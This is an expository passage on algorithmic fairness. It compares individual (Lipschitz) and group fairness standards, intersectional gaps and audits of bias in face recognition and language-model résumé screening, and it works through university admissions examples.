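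Participants called the different ratings fair 54 per cent of the time when they saw only the records, 56 per cent with race, 54 per cent with sex and 58 per cent with age. None of the differences was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues still conclude that the metric should include age and sex and ignore race, but they base this on participants' written reasons and on legal arguments. The records-only result is awkward for the whole approach, because participants accepted opposite ratings for two similar records more often than not. They either saw differences that the metric missed or did not share the principle behind it.

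### Fleisher's four objections

Fleisher argues that similar treatment cannot be the definition of fairness. The first objection is that constant rules, which give everyone the same outcome, can be unfair. A university that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, yet those who could have succeeded there have a legitimate complaint. A defender might say that this university is unjust or foolish but not unfair. Fleisher answers that nobody would correct a rejected applicant who used the word "unfair". The objection shows that the Lipschitz condition is not a complete definition of fairness, but does not rule out using it as one requirement among several.

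The second objection applies to learned metrics. Averaging many people's answers removes random errors but preserves a prejudice that they share. Olson and colleagues' method is open to this objection because it treats mistakes as random departures from a true metric. If the experts all underrate green applicants in the same way, the algorithm will learn the biased metric accurately. Fleisher suggests adding group checks, which can reveal a bias that shows only in the totals.

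Fleisher's third objection is that choosing a metric requires the moral judgements the metric was supposed to supply. One university favours white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. Another adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores because they have had less access to test preparation. Under its rule, a Black applicant with 1250 counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each university can produce a metric under which its rule is individually fair, and distinguishing the two requires a prior view about which uses of race are fair. The best reply, which Fleisher partly accepts, is that a metric is still useful once people have made those judgements, because they can use it to combine the judgements and find decisions that are inconsistent with them.

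The last objection concerns values that have no common scale. Bridget and Claire have the same grades and test scores, but Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and an admissions committee cannot choose between them. Claire then retakes the SAT and gains 20 points, but the committee still cannot choose. Suppose the committee measures how far each applicant is from an ideal applicant, Alice. According to Fleisher, the committee's indecision means that Bridget is as far from Alice as Claire was before the retake, and as far as Claire is after it. But the retake brought Claire closer to Alice, so no set of distances can meet all these conditions.

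This argument treats distance from Alice as a measure of quality, which the Lipschitz condition does not require. Dwork and colleagues note that a metric based on several attributes does not clearly measure quality. A distance of 0.1 between Bridget and Claire would only limit how much their chances could differ, without requiring the committee to rank them. But someone would still have to justify choosing 0.1 rather than 0.2, which means weighing charity against science.

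### Gerrymandering an individually fair rule

*Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2023) applies Dwork and colleagues' criticism of statistical parity to the Lipschitz condition. Scores that satisfy the condition still satisfy it after any change that moves no two scores further apart, and some such changes do harm.

One of them is a fold. Suppose job applicants have fair suitability scores between 0 and 1, and an employer wants to harm a group concentrated between 0.5 and 0.6. The employer leaves scores below 0.5 alone, reverses the order between 0.5 and 0.6, and lowers all higher scores by 0.2. A score of 0.5 stays the same, 0.55 becomes 0.45 and 0.6 becomes 0.4. The group's stronger candidates now rank below its weaker ones, much as in the self-fulfilling prophecy that Dwork and colleagues raised as an objection to parity. Yet no two applicants' scores are further apart than before.

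A drawback of the attack is that everyone who scored above 0.6 also loses 0.2. In an earlier version of the paper, Räz (2022) notes that whether the attack is worthwhile depends on how the groups are spread over the scores and on what the employer wants. Even if two groups are equally common in the reversed range, the employer may still gain if harming one matters more to them than sparing the other. A requirement to preserve the order of merit would also block the attack, which works only because the Lipschitz condition limits the gap between two applicants' outcomes but not which of them ranks higher.

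Räz's other objection concerns the metric. If the applicants' data include something unique to each person, such as a fingerprint, a metric can put every two people at distance 1. Every rule then passes, including Policy B. If the metric puts everyone at distance 0, only constant rules pass. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) makes the opposite objection, that supposedly individual models still generalise across people who share the same features. Räz answers that sufficiently detailed features remove the generalisation but also the protection. A public metric that excludes irrelevant features would prevent the abuse, if people can agree on which features are irrelevant.

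Räz's earlier version proposes an ideal called Leibniz fairness, under which someone works out the right chances for every person in the pool, taking all considerations into account. This leaves no room for manipulation, but it also provides no general rule, because a single new applicant might require redoing the whole exercise.

### Eva's alternative: compare base rates

*Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva 2024) applies the idea of similar treatment to groups. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average predicted scores to equal the difference between their base rates. In the UNEQUAL pool, 60 per cent of blue men and 20 per cent of green women are qualified, so blue men's average predicted chance of being qualified would have to be 0.4 higher than green women's. In the EQUAL pool, all four groups would have to have the same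 average.

This standard requires the scores to differ by no more than the base rates, which is a Lipschitz condition for groups, and by no less. The second requirement has an individual counterpart that Dwork and colleagues did not propose. Eva calls it the inverse Lipschitz condition, and it requires a rule to treat dissimilar people differently, which would exclude most constant rules. Adding it to the individual Lipschitz condition would still not require a rule to favour the qualified, because a lottery that favours the unqualified by exactly the distance between the two types meets both conditions.

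Eva argues for comparing groups because their base rates give a natural measure of similarity, while a single person has no base rate. To obtain a metric for individuals, developers might train a second algorithm to find the features that best predict success. They would then need to check whether that algorithm was fair, and doing so with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric. Equally accurate algorithms may also rely on different features and so produce different metrics, with no principled way to choose between them.

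Eva concedes that base rate tracking misses some unfairness within groups. If an algorithm swaps the scores of a strong and a weak applicant from the same group, the group's average stays the same. Eva proposes adding other group measures, such as equal error rates, which would detect swaps on a large scale, and concludes that group standards diagnose unfairness at least as well as the Lipschitz condition.

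Policy B is a counterexample if the conclusion covers decisions as well as predictions. Its average offer and error rates are the same in every intersection, and so are the base rates. If the offers were predictions, they would be miscalibrated, because a quarter of the people marked 0 are in fact qualified. But rejecting someone for lack of places is not a prediction that they would fail. Eva's argument concerns predictive algorithms, and a good one would give Adams and Young the same score. The university treats them unequally only afterwards, when it uses the alphabet to decide which equally qualified applicants get the places.

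## When individual fairness and group fairness agree or conflict

In the EQUAL pool, a lottery among the 160 qualified applicants meets both kinds of standard, because every intersection also has an expected admission rate of 20 per cent. Policy C is the same lottery in the UNEQUAL pool. Each qualified applicant still has a one-half chance of a place, but the expected admission rate is 25 per cent for men and 15 per cent for women. The gap is wider between blue men, at 30 per cent, and green women, at 10 per cent.

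The university could restore parity by sex with separate lotteries for qualified men and qualified women, each for 40 places, but a qualified man would then have a 40 per cent chance of a place and a qualified woman a 67 per cent chance. If the similarity metric puts equally qualified people at distance 0, all 6,000 pairs of a qualified man and a qualified woman violate the Lipschitz condition.

In the UNEQUAL pool, the university can meet both individual fairness and parity only by ignoring qualification and holding its lottery among all 400 applicants. Individual fairness under this metric requires every qualified applicant to have the same chance of admission, p, and every unqualified applicant the same chance, q. The expected admission rate is then 0.5p + 0.5q for men and 0.3p + 0.7q for women, a difference of 0.2(p − q), which is zero only if p = q. In a lottery among all applicants,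 an average of 48 of the 80 places go to unqualified people.

### The earthmover theorem

Dwork and colleagues proved how far an individually fair, or Lipschitz, rule can depart from parity. If no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest gap in average chances that such a rule can produce between two groups equals the earthmover distance between those groups.

To picture this distance, treat each group as a heap of earth with a total weight of 1, spread evenly over its members. Moving a weight h(x, y) from person x to person y costs that weight times the distance d(x, y). The earthmover distance is the lowest total cost of turning the first heap into the second:

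minimum of Σ h(x, y) × d(x, y)

Suppose the metric puts equally qualified people at distance 0 and all other pairs at distance 1. Qualified people hold 0.5 of the men's weight and 0.3 of the women's. Moving weight between equally qualified people adds nothing to the earthmover distance, so the distance between men and women is 0.2, the weight that must move from qualified to unqualified people. For blue men and green women, the weights on qualified people are 0.6 and 0.2, so the distance is 0.4.

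No rule can exceed this limit, because a plan for moving the earth splits the gap between two groups' average chances into gaps between pairs of people, and the Lipschitz condition limits each of those to d(x, y). Dwork and colleagues use linear programming duality to show that some rule reaches the limit. That part of the proof needs distances of at most 1, because two people's chances cannot differ by more than 1.

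The theorem does not account for the number of places. A gap of 0.2 between men and women arises only if the university admits all 160 qualified applicants. With 80 places, the largest possible gap is 0.1, which Policy C produces. If the metric puts qualified and unqualified people only 0.3 apart, the earthmover distance between men and women also falls, to 0.06. The university then narrows the gap by giving unqualified applicants of both sexes a better chance of admission.

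Individual and group fairness agree when groups contain similar mixes of people under the chosen metric. In the EQUAL pool, the earthmover distance between any two intersections of colour and sex is zero under either metric, so every individually fair rule produces parity by colour, by sex and by both together.

When two groups are far apart on the similarity metric, the Lipschitz condition does little to protect either one from someone who wants to harm it. Dwork and colleagues imagine a lender that shows one loan advertisement to people with high credit scores and another, with worse terms, to people with low scores. A minority makes up 10 per cent of the population, and 90 per cent of its members have low scores, compared with 10 per cent of the majority. A lender hostile to the minority could replace the second advertisement with an insulting message. The lender would then drive away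 90 per cent of the minority and only 10 per cent of the majority, while still treating similar people alike.

### Fair affirmative action

For groups that are far apart, Dwork and colleagues propose a procedure they call fair affirmative action. It imposes parity between two groups and keeps the Lipschitz condition within each, but relaxes the condition between them.

Suppose women are the protected group. The university first assigns each woman a probability of being matched to each man. The matches must cover the men evenly, be similar for similar women, and keep the total distance between matched people as small as possible. The university then finds the best individually fair rule for the men alone, using a loss function that also counts the effect on the women matched to them. Each woman receives the average chance of the men she is matched to.

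In the UNEQUAL pool, the 60 qualified women match only with qualified men. Some qualified men are left unmatched, so each of the 140 unqualified women matches with a qualified man with probability 2/7 and an unqualified man with probability 5/7. If 40 places go to men, each qualified man and each qualified woman has a 40 per cent chance of a place. Each unqualified woman has two-sevenths of that chance, or about 11 per cent.

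| | Policy C | Separate lotteries | Fair affirmative action |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chance for a qualified man | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Chance for a qualified woman | 50% | 67% | 40% |
| Chance for an unqualified man | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chance for an unqualified woman | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Expected admission rate, men | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Expected admission rate, women | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| Qualified people among the 80 admitted | 80 | 80 | 64 |

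Separate lotteries look better in this table because they reach parity without admitting anyone unqualified, but they depend on the university's goodwill. If a regulator required only parity and similar treatment within each sex, a hostile university could give all 40 of the women's places to unqualified women, as in the self-fulfilling prophecy. Matching prevents this because qualified women have the same chances as qualified men. However, in this pool it gives 16 places to unqualified women, and unqualified men can object that they have no such chance.

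Dwork and colleagues also mention adjusting the metric instead. If unequal access to resources has left some people's potential undeveloped, the strongest members of a disadvantaged group may be more like the strongest members of the other group than their records show. Dwork and colleagues leave open how to give preference to several overlapping protected groups, such as women and green applicants.

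### What the incompatibility results assume

Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, prove that the two standards conflict for an institution that wants parity with the smallest loss of accuracy. They start with an existing model's predictions and look for the smallest adjustment, measured by squared changes, that gives every group the same distribution of predictions. In their admissions example, a university predicts students' grades after four years. If there are equal numbers of men and women, the best adjustment gives a man and a woman at the same percentile of their own sex the average of their two predictions.

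Suppose men's predictions are 0.4 grade points higher than women's at every percentile. The adjustment lowers each man's prediction by 0.2 and raises each woman's by 0.2. A man and a woman who both started at 3.2 end up at 3.0 and 3.4. Their original distance was 0, so even a Lipschitz condition that allowed a thousand times that distance would require their adjusted predictions to be equal. A partial adjustment, however small, violates the condition for the same reason.

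The theorem assumes that the original predictions do not already satisfy parity and that the adjustment is defined for every possible prediction in every group. It covers only the adjustments that sacrifice the least accuracy for the parity they achieve. Xu and Strohmer deliberately exclude constant predictions, which meet both standards but are useless for selection. An institution can therefore have both parity and individual fairness, but it must give up more accuracy than parity alone would require.

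A looser individual standard removes some of the conflict. It requires people who start within a distance ε of each other to end within a distance δ, so two people with identical records can receive slightly different predictions. Xu and Strohmer show that the best adjustment meets this standard if it moves nobody by more than (δ − ε)/2. In the grades example, with ε at 0.1, full parity meets the standard if δ is at least 0.5. If δ is only 0.3, the university can move each prediction by 0.1 and still meet the standard, which closes half of the gap.

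Xu and Strohmer describe the conflict between group and individual fairness as one between relative and absolute similarity. The best adjustment for parity treats people alike if they rank the same within their own group, as the US employment service did when it ranked job-seekers within their ethnic groups. The Lipschitz condition compares people across the whole pool.

Other researchers have built methods that trade the two standards off. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, review 16 works that address both. The most common approach trains a model to minimise a sum of three terms:

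prediction error + λ₁ × group unfairness + λ₂ × individual unfairness

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the trade-off between the model's goals, and the review finds little guidance on how to choose them. Most of the methods were tested on a few standard datasets about income, criminal defendants and borrowers, and only 56 per cent have public code. The two kinds of fairness are compatible in some pools, including those in which the groups are alike, such as EQUAL, so Benítez-Peña and colleagues go too far when they write that the two are incompatible except in trivial cases.

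### Unfairness between groups and within them

The standards discussed so far give a verdict of fair or unfair. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, measure the amount of unfairness instead, using indices that economists developed for income inequality. They first assign each person a benefit from the decision:

b = D − Y + 1

A qualified applicant who is rejected has a benefit of 0, an unqualified applicant who is admitted has 2, and everyone else has 1. Speicher and colleagues then calculate how unequal the benefits are. In their experiments they use

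E = 1/(2n) × Σ [(b/μ)² − 1]

where n is the number of people and μ the average benefit. E is zero if everyone benefits equally. For any division of the population into separate groups, E splits exactly into two parts. The between-group part is the value E would have if each person received their group's average benefit. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group.

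Suppose the draw under Policy C admits 50 men and 30 women. The 80 qualified people who are rejected have a benefit of 0 and the other 320 people have 1, so E is 0.125. The average benefit is 0.75 for men and 0.85 for women, and the between-group part is 0.002, or 1.6 per cent of the total. Men do worse on this measure because more of them are qualified and rejected. To measure departures from statistical parity, Speicher and colleagues count an offer as 1 and a rejection as 0. Women then have the lower average, and the between-group part is again 1.6 per cent of the total.

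Separate lotteries for men and women reduce the between-group part of unfairness to zero if the benefit is an offer. If the benefit depends on qualification, the separate lotteries raise that part to 6 per cent, because 60 qualified men and only 20 qualified women lose out. Total unfairness stays the same on both measures because the university still admits 80 qualified people.

Speicher and colleagues prove that reducing the between-group part alone can increase total unfairness. They also measured this part in income data for 44,434 people and COMPAS data for 5,786 defendants. It was a small fraction of the total, and methods designed to remove it sometimes increased inequality within groups.

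A small between-group part can still reflect a serious group disadvantage. The 1.6 per cent under Policy C corresponds to admission rates of 25 and 15 per cent. With an offer as the benefit, the between-group part would be only 25 per cent of the total even if the university admitted 80 men and no women. The index also does not depend on how the university chose among equally qualified people. A lottery and an alphabetical rule that admits the same numbers receive the same score, so the index measures something different from the Lipschitz condition.

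Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, made a similar comparison for recommender systems, which suggest items to users. They ran four language models as recommenders, each with two kinds of prompt, on data about films, jobs and music. They scored how good each user's recommendations were and measured how unequal the scores were between groups defined by three attributes together, and between individual users. For one model's film recommendations, the Gini index, on which 0 means perfect equality, was 0.130 between groups and 0.705 between individuals. Inequality within groups was always greater than inequality between them. No individual measure consistently ranked the systems in the same order as a group measure, although the same system was fairest by the Gini index at both levels.

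Part of the difference arises because averages vary less than the individual scores behind them, even when people are assigned to groups at random. About 62 per cent of users in the film example received no suitable recommendation, which alone puts the individual Gini index above 0.6. Rampisela and colleagues also define individual fairness as equally good recommendations for everyone, without considering which users are similar. Their results show that group averages can hide large differences between people, but not that those differences are unfair.

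### Rival principles or rival beliefs?

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, by the computer scientist Reuben Binns, denies that the two kinds of standard express rival principles. The argument runs as follows:

1. Individual fairness appeals to consistency, the principle that like cases should be treated alike. Group fairness appeals to egalitarianism, here the view that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose.
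2. Consistency settles nothing until someone decides which features make two cases alike.
3. That decision can draw on egalitarian judgements. If two applicants have the same exam mark but one took the exam in a second language, a university may consider that applicant better qualified.
4. Each belief about why groups differ can therefore be expressed through an individual standard or a group standard.

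| Belief about the gap between groups | Individual standard | Group standard |
|---|---|---|
| It comes from personal choices | Metric based on unadjusted records | Equal calibration |
| It comes from unjust structures | Metric adjusted for group membership | Statistical parity |

An adjusted metric could add SAT points for a disadvantaged group, as in Fleisher's example. Binns concludes that the usual conflict between individual and group fairness arises when people combine an unadjusted metric with statistical parity, because the two reflect different beliefs. A rejected applicant with a higher raw score than an admitted one can object to the adjustment only by disputing the belief behind it.

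Policy C supports much of this argument. If the gap between men and women comes from personal choices, the unadjusted metric is appropriate and there is no reason to require equal admission rates. Suppose instead that unjust schooling caused the whole gap. Under fair conditions, 100 women would have qualified, as 100 men did, so 40 women now counted as unqualified should count as similar to the 160 qualified applicants. A lottery among these 200 people gives each a 40 per cent chance, so the university can expect to admit 40 men and 40 women, which satisfies both parity and the adjusted individual standard.

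The university still has to find those 40 women. It may be able to work out how many there are from a belief about the cause of the gap, but not who they are. If it has exam marks, it could choose the women who came closest to qualifying. If it knows only who is qualified and who is not, it cannot distinguish the 40 from the other 100. Fair affirmative action therefore gives all 140 a small chance, and on average 16 of them get in, the same number as in the lottery among 200. Parity alone does not require the university to find the 40, because it also permits separate lotteries that give every woman's place to someone who had already qualified. Two standards based on the same belief can thus benefit different women.

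Even people who agree completely about why the groups differ can disagree about who should correct the injustice, so the conflict can remain. A university could accept that schools failed girls and still choose Policy C, because it thinks the remedy is up to the schools and it wants students who are ready for its courses now. Binns recognises this question of responsibility and considers it potentially even more politically fraught than the question of causes.

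Individual and group standards are not interchangeable even when people agree, although Binns writes that a panel which blames structural discrimination could equally choose either. The EQUAL pool has no gap to explain, but a university that checked only group averages there would not notice that Policy B, the alphabetical rule, fails the Lipschitz condition.

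## Why fairness by race and by sex can miss their intersection

Policy B passes every group check because it treats the four intersections alike and is arbitrary only within them. A university can also pass the checks by colour and by sex while treating the intersections very differently. Under Policy A, the university again fills its 80 places from the EQUAL pool, where 40 of the 100 applicants in each intersection are qualified. It admits only qualified applicants, in these numbers:

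| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blue | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Green | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Both colours | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

Policy A meets statistical parity by colour and by sex. It also meets equal opportunity, because half of the qualified applicants of each colour and each sex get in. Equalised odds and predictive parity hold too, since the university admits nobody unqualified. Yet the university admits 75 per cent of qualified blue men and green women, but only 25 per cent of qualified blue women and green men. If a rejected green man complains of racial discrimination, the university can reply that green applicants do as well as blue ones, and if he complains of sex discrimination, that men do as well as women.

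Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, meaning that a decision rule passes a fairness check on each predefined group but treats some subgroup of them much worse. Policy A is a milder version of their example. In their example, the population is split evenly by race and by sex, and a rule gives the favourable decision to every Black man and every white woman, and to nobody else. Each race and each sex then has a favourable-decision rate of 50 per cent, but Black women and white men have a rate of zero. If half the people in every intersection are qualified, the rule also satisfies equal opportunity for both race and sex.

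This pattern can arise without anyone intending it. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after training standard machine-learning methods on real data. The usual checks are poorly suited to detecting them because most fairness measures are defined for a single protected attribute, usually one with two values, as Bian and You (2025) observe in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*.

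### What equal rates guarantee

Equal rates at every intersection guarantee equal rates by colour and by sex. To prove it, suppose every intersection has the same admission rate, r. Combine any of the intersections, with n₁, n₂ and so on applicants. Nobody belongs to two intersections, so the number admitted from the combined group is

r·n₁ + r·n₂ + … = r × (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Dividing by the size of the combined group gives r again. Blue applicants are blue men and blue women combined, and women are blue women and green women combined, so both have the rate r. The same proof works for equal opportunity if n₁, n₂ and so on count only qualified applicants. If the subgroup rates are only roughly equal, the combined rate is their weighted average, so it lies between the lowest and the highest.

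Policy A shows that the converse is false. The proof covers only groups made of whole intersections, so it does not rule out unfairness to applicants whose surnames come late in the alphabet, who lose out under Policy B.

Admission rates at the intersections can differ even when both single-attribute checks pass. If a policy admits x more blue men than the overall rate would give, it must admit x fewer blue women, because blue applicants as a whole are admitted at the overall rate. It must also admit x fewer green men, because men as a whole are admitted at that rate too, and therefore x more green women. Under Policy A, x is 10.

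In a pool with four equal intersections, a university that passes both checks therefore cannot single out green women. If it rejects all of them, it must reject all the blue men as well. This protection disappears when green women are few, because the same number of lost places is then a much larger share of their group. Suppose the 400 applicants were distributed as follows:

| Intersection | Applicants | Admitted | Admission rate |
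|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blue men | 180 | 32 | 18% |
| Blue women | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| Green men | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| Green women | 20 | 0 | 0% |

The rate is still exactly 20 per cent for both colours and both sexes. But green women and blue men, as groups, have each lost four of the places they would have had at the overall rate. That is all of the green women's places and about a ninth of the blue men's. Buyl and De Bie give a similar example, in which lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women both do badly, and the women do worse because there are fewer of them.

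More such patterns are possible when there are more attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes create 1,024 intersections, but fixing the overall admission rate and requiring parity on each attribute imposes only 11 equations on the intersections' rates.

### Interaction and compounding

Checking one attribute at a time can also reveal a gap but understate its size. Under Policy C, the lottery among qualified applicants in the UNEQUAL pool, men are 1.67 times as likely to get in as women, and blue applicants are 1.67 times as likely as green ones. But blue men are three times as likely to get in as green women, with admission rates of 30 per cent and 10 per cent. Blue women and green men both have a rate of 20 per cent.

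Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, give a formula that separates the two patterns. The interaction between colour and sex is

P(offer | green woman) − P(offer | blue woman) − P(offer | green man) + P(offer | blue man)

This is the colour gap among women minus the colour gap among men. It is zero if being green changes a woman's chance and a man's chance by the same number of percentage points.

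| | Policy A | Policy C |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women's rate minus men's | 0 points | −10 points |
| Green rate minus blue rate | 0 points | −10 points |
| Interaction | 40 points | 0 points |
| Highest rate divided by lowest | 3 | 3 |

The unequal treatment in Policy A comes entirely from the interaction between colour and sex. Being green lowers a man's rate by 20 points and raises a woman's by 20, so the two effects cancel in the averages. Under Policy C, the gaps by colour and by sex add up. Kanubala and Valera call the additive pattern "multiple discrimination" and reserve "intersectional discrimination" for cases like Policy A, in which neither attribute has an effect on average.

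A university that wanted equal admission rates could correct Policy C one attribute at a time, by moving five points from blue to green applicants and five from men to women. Every intersection would then be at 20 per cent. The same method would change nothing under Policy A, because its single-attribute gaps are already zero. The two patterns also differ in what they imply about discrimination. Policy C gives every qualified applicant the same chance, so its gaps come from differences in qualification between groups. In the EQUAL pool, such differences can't explain Policy A's gaps between intersections.

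Whether a pattern counts as additive depends partly on the scale. Policy C has no interaction when measured in percentage points, but it has one when measured in ratios, because green women get in at half the rate of green men while blue women get in at two-thirds the rate of blue men. Policy A has an interaction on either scale, because the colour with the higher rate among men has the lower rate among women.

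Kanubala and Valera tested whether existing measures of intersectional fairness can distinguish additive bias from bias through interaction. They generated five artificial loan datasets of 10,000 people each, which differed in the bias built into them. Four measures gave values near zero where there was no bias. They gave higher values for additive bias than for bias through interaction alone, and the highest where both were present. Kanubala and Valera conclude that the measures are more sensitive to additive bias.

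That conclusion is doubtful, because the ranking depends on how strong they made each bias. Their interaction term also applies only to Black women, so it shifts the averages for all women and Black people, but their definition of intersectional discrimination requires those averages to show no gap. Their broader criticism, that the measures do not distinguish the two sources, is sound. For example, one of the four measures, which subtracts the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest from 1, gives 0.67 for both Policy A and Policy C.

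### When single-attribute rates are enough

Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, work out when single-attribute figures determine the intersectional one. They compare groups by the ratio of their rates and take logarithms, so that ratios which multiply become numbers which add. For offers, the ratio between the best-treated and worst-treated intersections equals the product of the single-attribute ratios if two conditions hold:

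1. The protected attributes are independent in the pool. With two colours and two sexes, this means that men make up the same share of blue applicants as of green ones.
2. The attributes are also independent among the people who receive offers, so men make up the same share of admitted blue applicants as of admitted green ones.

The reason is short. By the rules of probability,

P(offer | green woman) = P(offer) × P(green woman | offer) / P(green woman)

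The two conditions allow the last two probabilities to be split into a part for colour and a part for sex. Rearranging then gives

P(offer | green woman) = P(offer | green) × P(offer | woman) / P(offer)

Under Policy A, this formula predicts a rate of 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.2, or 20 per cent, for every intersection. The pool meets the condition on applicants, because half the applicants of each colour are men. Policy A breaks the condition on offers, because men are 30 of the 40 blue applicants admitted but only 10 of the 40 green ones.

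The formula is much more accurate for Policy C. It predicts about 31 per cent for blue men and 11 per cent for green women, a ratio of 2.78, while the true ratio is 3. The small error arises because men make up 60 per cent of the blue applicants the university expects to admit and 67 per cent of the green ones.

With only two attributes, the result saves no work, since anyone who can check the condition on offers already has the counts needed to calculate the four rates. But it explains why independence in the pool is not enough. The decision rule can itself make the attributes dependent among people who receive offers.

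Molina and Loiseau write that their conditions are "almost never randomly satisfied". Even so, their formula was reasonably close on average on real data with attributes such as sex, being overweight and not speaking English at home. It failed on artificial data in which ten attributes defined 1,024 intersections with random rates. Each single-attribute rate averages 512 of those intersections, so the random differences nearly cancel and the formula predicts almost no unfairness. How well single-attribute checks work therefore depends partly on how actual decision rules behave, which is an empirical question.

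### Face recognition

The best-known measurement of an intersectional gap is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify a person's sex from a photograph. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) recounts that error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. The programs also did worse on women than on men overall. A check by sex alone would have found that gap, but it would have understated the error rate for darker-skinned women by averaging them with lighter-skinned women.

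According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a follow-up audit in 2019 found that the companies had since updated their systems and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women.

Software that identifies people, rather than classifying their sex, showed similar gaps. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms from 99 vendors. When the algorithms searched a database for a face, they matched African American women with the wrong person more often than they did other groups, according to the trade publication ID Tech Wire. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that demographic disparities persisted in NIST's results of September 2026.

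British police use facial recognition software to compare a suspect's picture with more than 19 million custody photographs. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the software at a low setting, the rate of false matches was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, false matches were particularly common for Black women, which the combined figure for Black people does not show.

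Police kept using the system after its bias was measured. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces lobbied to use it after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Home Office said it had since bought an algorithm with no statistically significant bias. But in November 2026, police inspectors found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

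### Language models that assess applicants

Experiments with language models can isolate the effect of race and sex, because researchers can change an applicant's name and randomize everything else. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, generated about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They randomized work experience, education and skills, added names that signalled race and sex, and had GPT-3.5 score each résumé from 0 to 100.

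| Group | Average score compared with white men |
|---|---:|
| Black women | +0.379 |
| White women | +0.223 |
| Black men | −0.303 |

On average, Black applicants scored only 0.074 points below white ones, a gap that was not significant at the 5 per cent level. This gap is the average of two opposite effects. Black men scored 0.303 points below white men, and Black women scored 0.156 points above white women. The model could easily have passed a check by race alone, much as Policy A would, but it would have failed a check by sex because women scored 0.452 points above men.

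The differences are small on a 100-point scale but matter near a cut-off. If employers hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 per cent of applicants would succeed. A Black woman's chance would be 1.7 percentage points higher than a similar white man's, a white woman's 1.4 points higher and a Black man's 1.4 points lower. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) summarises a later version of the study, in which all five models tested favoured women and most penalised Black men. The worst-treated group was therefore Black men, an intersection of race and sex, although people often expect Black women to fare worst.

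Other experiments have found bias in different directions. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes one in which three models ranked over 550 real résumés by their similarity to job descriptions, using names associated with Black and white men and women. The University of Washington (2024) reported that the models favoured white-associated names in 85 per cent of tests and female-associated names in only 11 per cent. They never favoured Black men's names over white men's. These results match An and colleagues' findings about Black men but contradict their findings about women.

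*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés representing six combinations of race and sex with résumés that had no name. It found many significant differences, but not in a consistent direction. One model penalised only Black men applying for a human resources job. This result was exploratory and might not remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) also found a model that passed a fairness test by race but failed it by race and sex together. US regulators commonly look for discrimination when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate of the group selected most often. The language model DeepSeek R1 narrowly passed this test by race, with a ratio of 0.809, but its ratio fell to 0.620 when people were grouped by both race and sex. Some drop is expected, because the lowest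 of many small groups can look bad by chance. But even at the top of the margin of error, which was 0.084, the ratio would be about 0.70, still well below four-fifths.

Some recent audits still report one attribute at a time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name and asked whether to invite each applicant to a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. Models released from 2024 onwards either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names and women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or by sex, but Policy A would produce the same two results. The study tested names from all four intersections but reports the race and sex gaps separately, so readers cannot tell from those figures whether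 the model treats the intersections alike.

Their result for GPT-3.5-turbo also conflicts with An and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 favoured women. One team asked for a yes or no and the other for a score, and they used different profiles. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) finds that the effects of an audit's design can be as large as the demographic bias it measures.

Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, reports ratings by race, sex and education together. The experiment asked 18 models to rate applications for a loan, a job interview and a flat. Each prompt explicitly stated the applicant's race, sex, age, citizenship and education, while the finances or work record stayed the same. Across 17,280 ratings, white men without degrees had the lowest average in all three settings and Black women with degrees had the highest.

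| Difference in rating, in points out of 100 | Loan | Job interview | Flat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women over men | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Black over white applicants | 0.94 | 1.14 | 1.62 |
| Degree over no degree | 1.54 | 2.13 | 1.22 |
| Sum of the three | 3.01 | 3.64 | 3.56 |
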